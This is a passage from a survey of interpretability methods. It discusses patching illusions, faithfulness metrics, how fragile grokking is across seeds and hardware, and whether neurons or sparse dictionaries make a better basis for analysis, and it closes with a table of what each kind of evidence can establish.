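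Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control behavior. If the explanation has to be unique, they recommend stricter criteria, such as accounting for the parts of the network it leaves out. The compact proofs for permutation networks partly do this, because whatever the explanation misses lowers the guaranteed accuracy. Barez and colleagues have since proposed judging explanations on five dimensions instead of by a single score.

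### Patching that creates its own effect

Researchers often patch a single direction in a model's activations to test whether it carries certain information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

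Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activity from a run on 5, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as expected if the direction carried the input. But the third unit has not changed. The patch has turned a difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, into activity in the second, which is normally inactive.

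Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a store and John hands some milk to someone. The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. In one MLP layer, patching along the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, although patching the whole layer increased that preference by 8 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent.

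Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, counter in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such effects reflect how networks represent information and are not illusions. They applied the same removal test to the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the input. Patching then gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly rejected that unit.

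That result depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction shorter than before. If one rescales it to length 1, patching along it gives the full 5, but so does patching along the remaining part of the misleading direction. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network.

Wu and colleagues also note that the GPT-2 direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2 percent of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters because several components can contribute to one answer.

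A more recent approach compares the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching all the activity at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that if one splits the activity into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect on the output.

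Tanyel and Ayvaz often found that patching a trained direction changed a model's answer more than patching all the activity at the same place. At one word of a movie review, for example, the trained direction moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer 86 percent as far as replacing the entire input did, while patching all the activity at that word moved it only 10 percent as far. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of patching all the activity, instead of rewarding larger effects. They recommend always reporting the two effects together.

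The comparison shows how large an effect the network itself produces at that place, but not whether the direction represents the intended concept. One direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine also had a larger effect than the whole activation, 140.7 percent compared with 123.6 percent.

Many of the directions in the fine-tuning studies, including those for misalignment, are differences between averages. Tanyel and Ayvaz expect such directions to show little excess under patching. The directions that Venhoff and colleagues used to make base models reason are more open to doubt because they were trained to produce the desired tokens. However, Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test steering or ablation, the methods used in most of the fine-tuning studies.

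### Faithfulness scores and simplified models

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers disable the rest of the network. Suppose a component outputs 5, plus or minus 1 depending on the names in the prompt. Replacing its output with the average removes only the information about the names. Setting it to zero also removes the 5, which other parts of the network may need.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that scores are highly sensitive to such choices. In the task with Mary and John, zeroing tests for a circuit that includes the decision to produce a name. Averaging tests only how the model chooses the name, given that it will produce one. Both methods are reasonable, but they define different tasks, so a circuit found with one is a poor standard for judging circuits found with the other.

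The same caution applies to the circuit for finding objects in boxes. Prakash and colleagues left all the MLPs in place, so the circuit's perfect score in Llama-7B doesn't mean that the attention heads could do the task alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that patching in all the activity from a real run avoids having to choose between zeros and averages. However, this method doesn't measure how well a circuit performs. Barez and colleagues still list evaluation among the field's open problems.

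A related problem arises when researchers study a simplified version of a model. Friedman and colleagues found that the simplified version can match the original on familiar inputs but fail on new ones. Swaroop's rebuilt networks, by contrast, did much better than the originals on unseen additions, a difference that comparing them on the training data would not have revealed.

In modular addition, researchers can compare a simplified model with the original network on every possible input. For language models, they can only test the simplified model on new kinds of text and check its predictions by intervening in the original network. They can also use a less simplified model, as Hu and colleagues did with their adapters for reasoning models.

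### Differences between runs and over time

Even a correct analysis of one network may not apply to another training run. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) measured how often grokking occurs across many random seeds. Ootani fine-tuned a language model with 11,856 parameters on modular arithmetic and counted a run as successful if accuracy on unseen problems reached 70 percent.

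Ootani trained networks on addition modulo 10 with 300 seeds, once with one processor thread and once with four. The number of threads changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the results. This changed the outcome for 49 seeds, but the total number of successes hardly changed (74 with one thread and 81 with four). Switching from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, with 86 successes on one and 85 on the other.

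Ootani found no effect on grokking from using a GPU or changing the number of threads when comparing the same seeds under both conditions. Early runs had suggested that a GPU suppresses grokking and that the number of threads affects how often it happens. The model also learned ab + cd modulo 10 in all five runs trained on 40 percent of the possible problems. It had seemed unable to learn this task because all ten runs trained on about 8 percent failed.

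This model is a mild case of grokking, since its training accuracy was never far ahead of its accuracy on unseen problems. All the runs started from the same pre-trained weights, so the seeds varied only the data split and the order of the examples. In the first study, a weight decay of 1 prevented generalization. When Ootani later trained from random weights, every network grokked at the two strongest weight decay settings, but these went only up to 0.3.

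The timing of grokking seems fairly stable away from the boundary between setups that generalize and setups that don't. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) repeated ten training setups with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the time to grok was typically 8 percent of the average, and the largest figure, 18 percent, came from a setup near the boundary. Single runs are therefore most misleading near the boundary, where a small change can decide whether a network generalizes at all.

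Results also depend on when a network is measured. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding in MLPs that learn modular arithmetic. The rank when test accuracy first reached 90 percent was typically three to five times the rank after long training. In transformers, it was 1.3 to 1.5 times the rank after long training.

A measurement at the jump can also hide differences between networks. Two of Truong's MLP setups had effective ranks of about 46 and 48 at the jump, but about 42 and 12 after long training.

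Truong does not claim that any particular study drew the wrong conclusion from such a measurement, and several studies followed their networks for longer. Jeong and colleagues, for example, saw the embeddings of their S₅ networks keep moving toward the target subspace after generalization. But a measurement at the end of training can also mislead. The rank of one of Truong's MLPs stayed at about 22 long after grokking, then dropped to about 4. Researchers therefore need to check that a measure has leveled off, not just that training was long.

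### Neurons or learned dictionaries

Researchers turned to sparse dictionaries because single neurons in large models each seemed to have several unrelated meanings. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having unrelated concepts share neurons. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, challenged this view.

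In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 had been interpretable. After he improved the model's design, keeping its size and training data the same, at least 99 percent were. He attributes much of the remaining mixture of meanings to neurons that start by detecting one thing and extend to related things. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting strong positive and strong negative activity separately.

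Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this approach on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. This model was 95 percent accurate at distinguishing passages that activated the neuron from random text. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, they reversed 73 percent of the recoverable damage caused by removing them.

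In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and built a method for tracing circuits in the neuron basis. Neurons have the advantage of being part of the original model. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders are trained separately and can introduce their own errors. For example, crosscoders made concepts shared by base and chat models look specific to the chat models. Barez and colleagues also list duplicate features and differences between random seeds among the problems with sparse autoencoders.

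The case for analyzing neurons is weaker when a behavior depends on many small effects. Descriptions based on strong activations could easily miss the small shifts across many neurons that Yang and colleagues used to reduce toxicity. Researchers also used dictionaries to find the persona latents behind emergent misalignment, and they can use crosscoders to compare models whose neurons don't correspond.

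Random text is also an easy comparison, because it is mostly unrelated to what a neuron detects. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles, and Cammarata calls his account a working hypothesis whose percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. The results make neurons a reasonable place to start, but they do not show that dictionaries are unnecessary. Even in the permutation networks, where each neuron follows a simple formula, researchers had to work out how groups of neurons cancel each other's errors before they could explain the networks' answers.

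### What each kind of evidence can establish

The table orders the evidence from weakest to strongest, but only roughly, because different kinds of evidence answer different questions. For example, changing how a network is trained can show what speeds up learning without explaining how the finished network works.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
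| Correlation | Two quantities change together | Whether either affects the other | Expert routes and benchmark scores in OLMoE |
| Probe | Information is present in the activity | Whether the network uses it | Whose turn it is in tic-tac-toe |
| Ablation | Performance depends on a part | What the part computes | Ten combinations of neurons in addition modulo 113 |
| Patching | Activity from another run or model can change the answer | Whether the network normally produces that effect in the same way | Position information for finding objects in boxes |
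| Intervention in training | Changing one factor changes what or how fast a network learns | How the finished network computes | Rotated starting embeddings on S₅ |
| Proof | A particular network reaches a minimum accuracy over all its inputs | Whether the explanation is unique or applies to other networks | Guaranteed accuracy for networks on S₅ |
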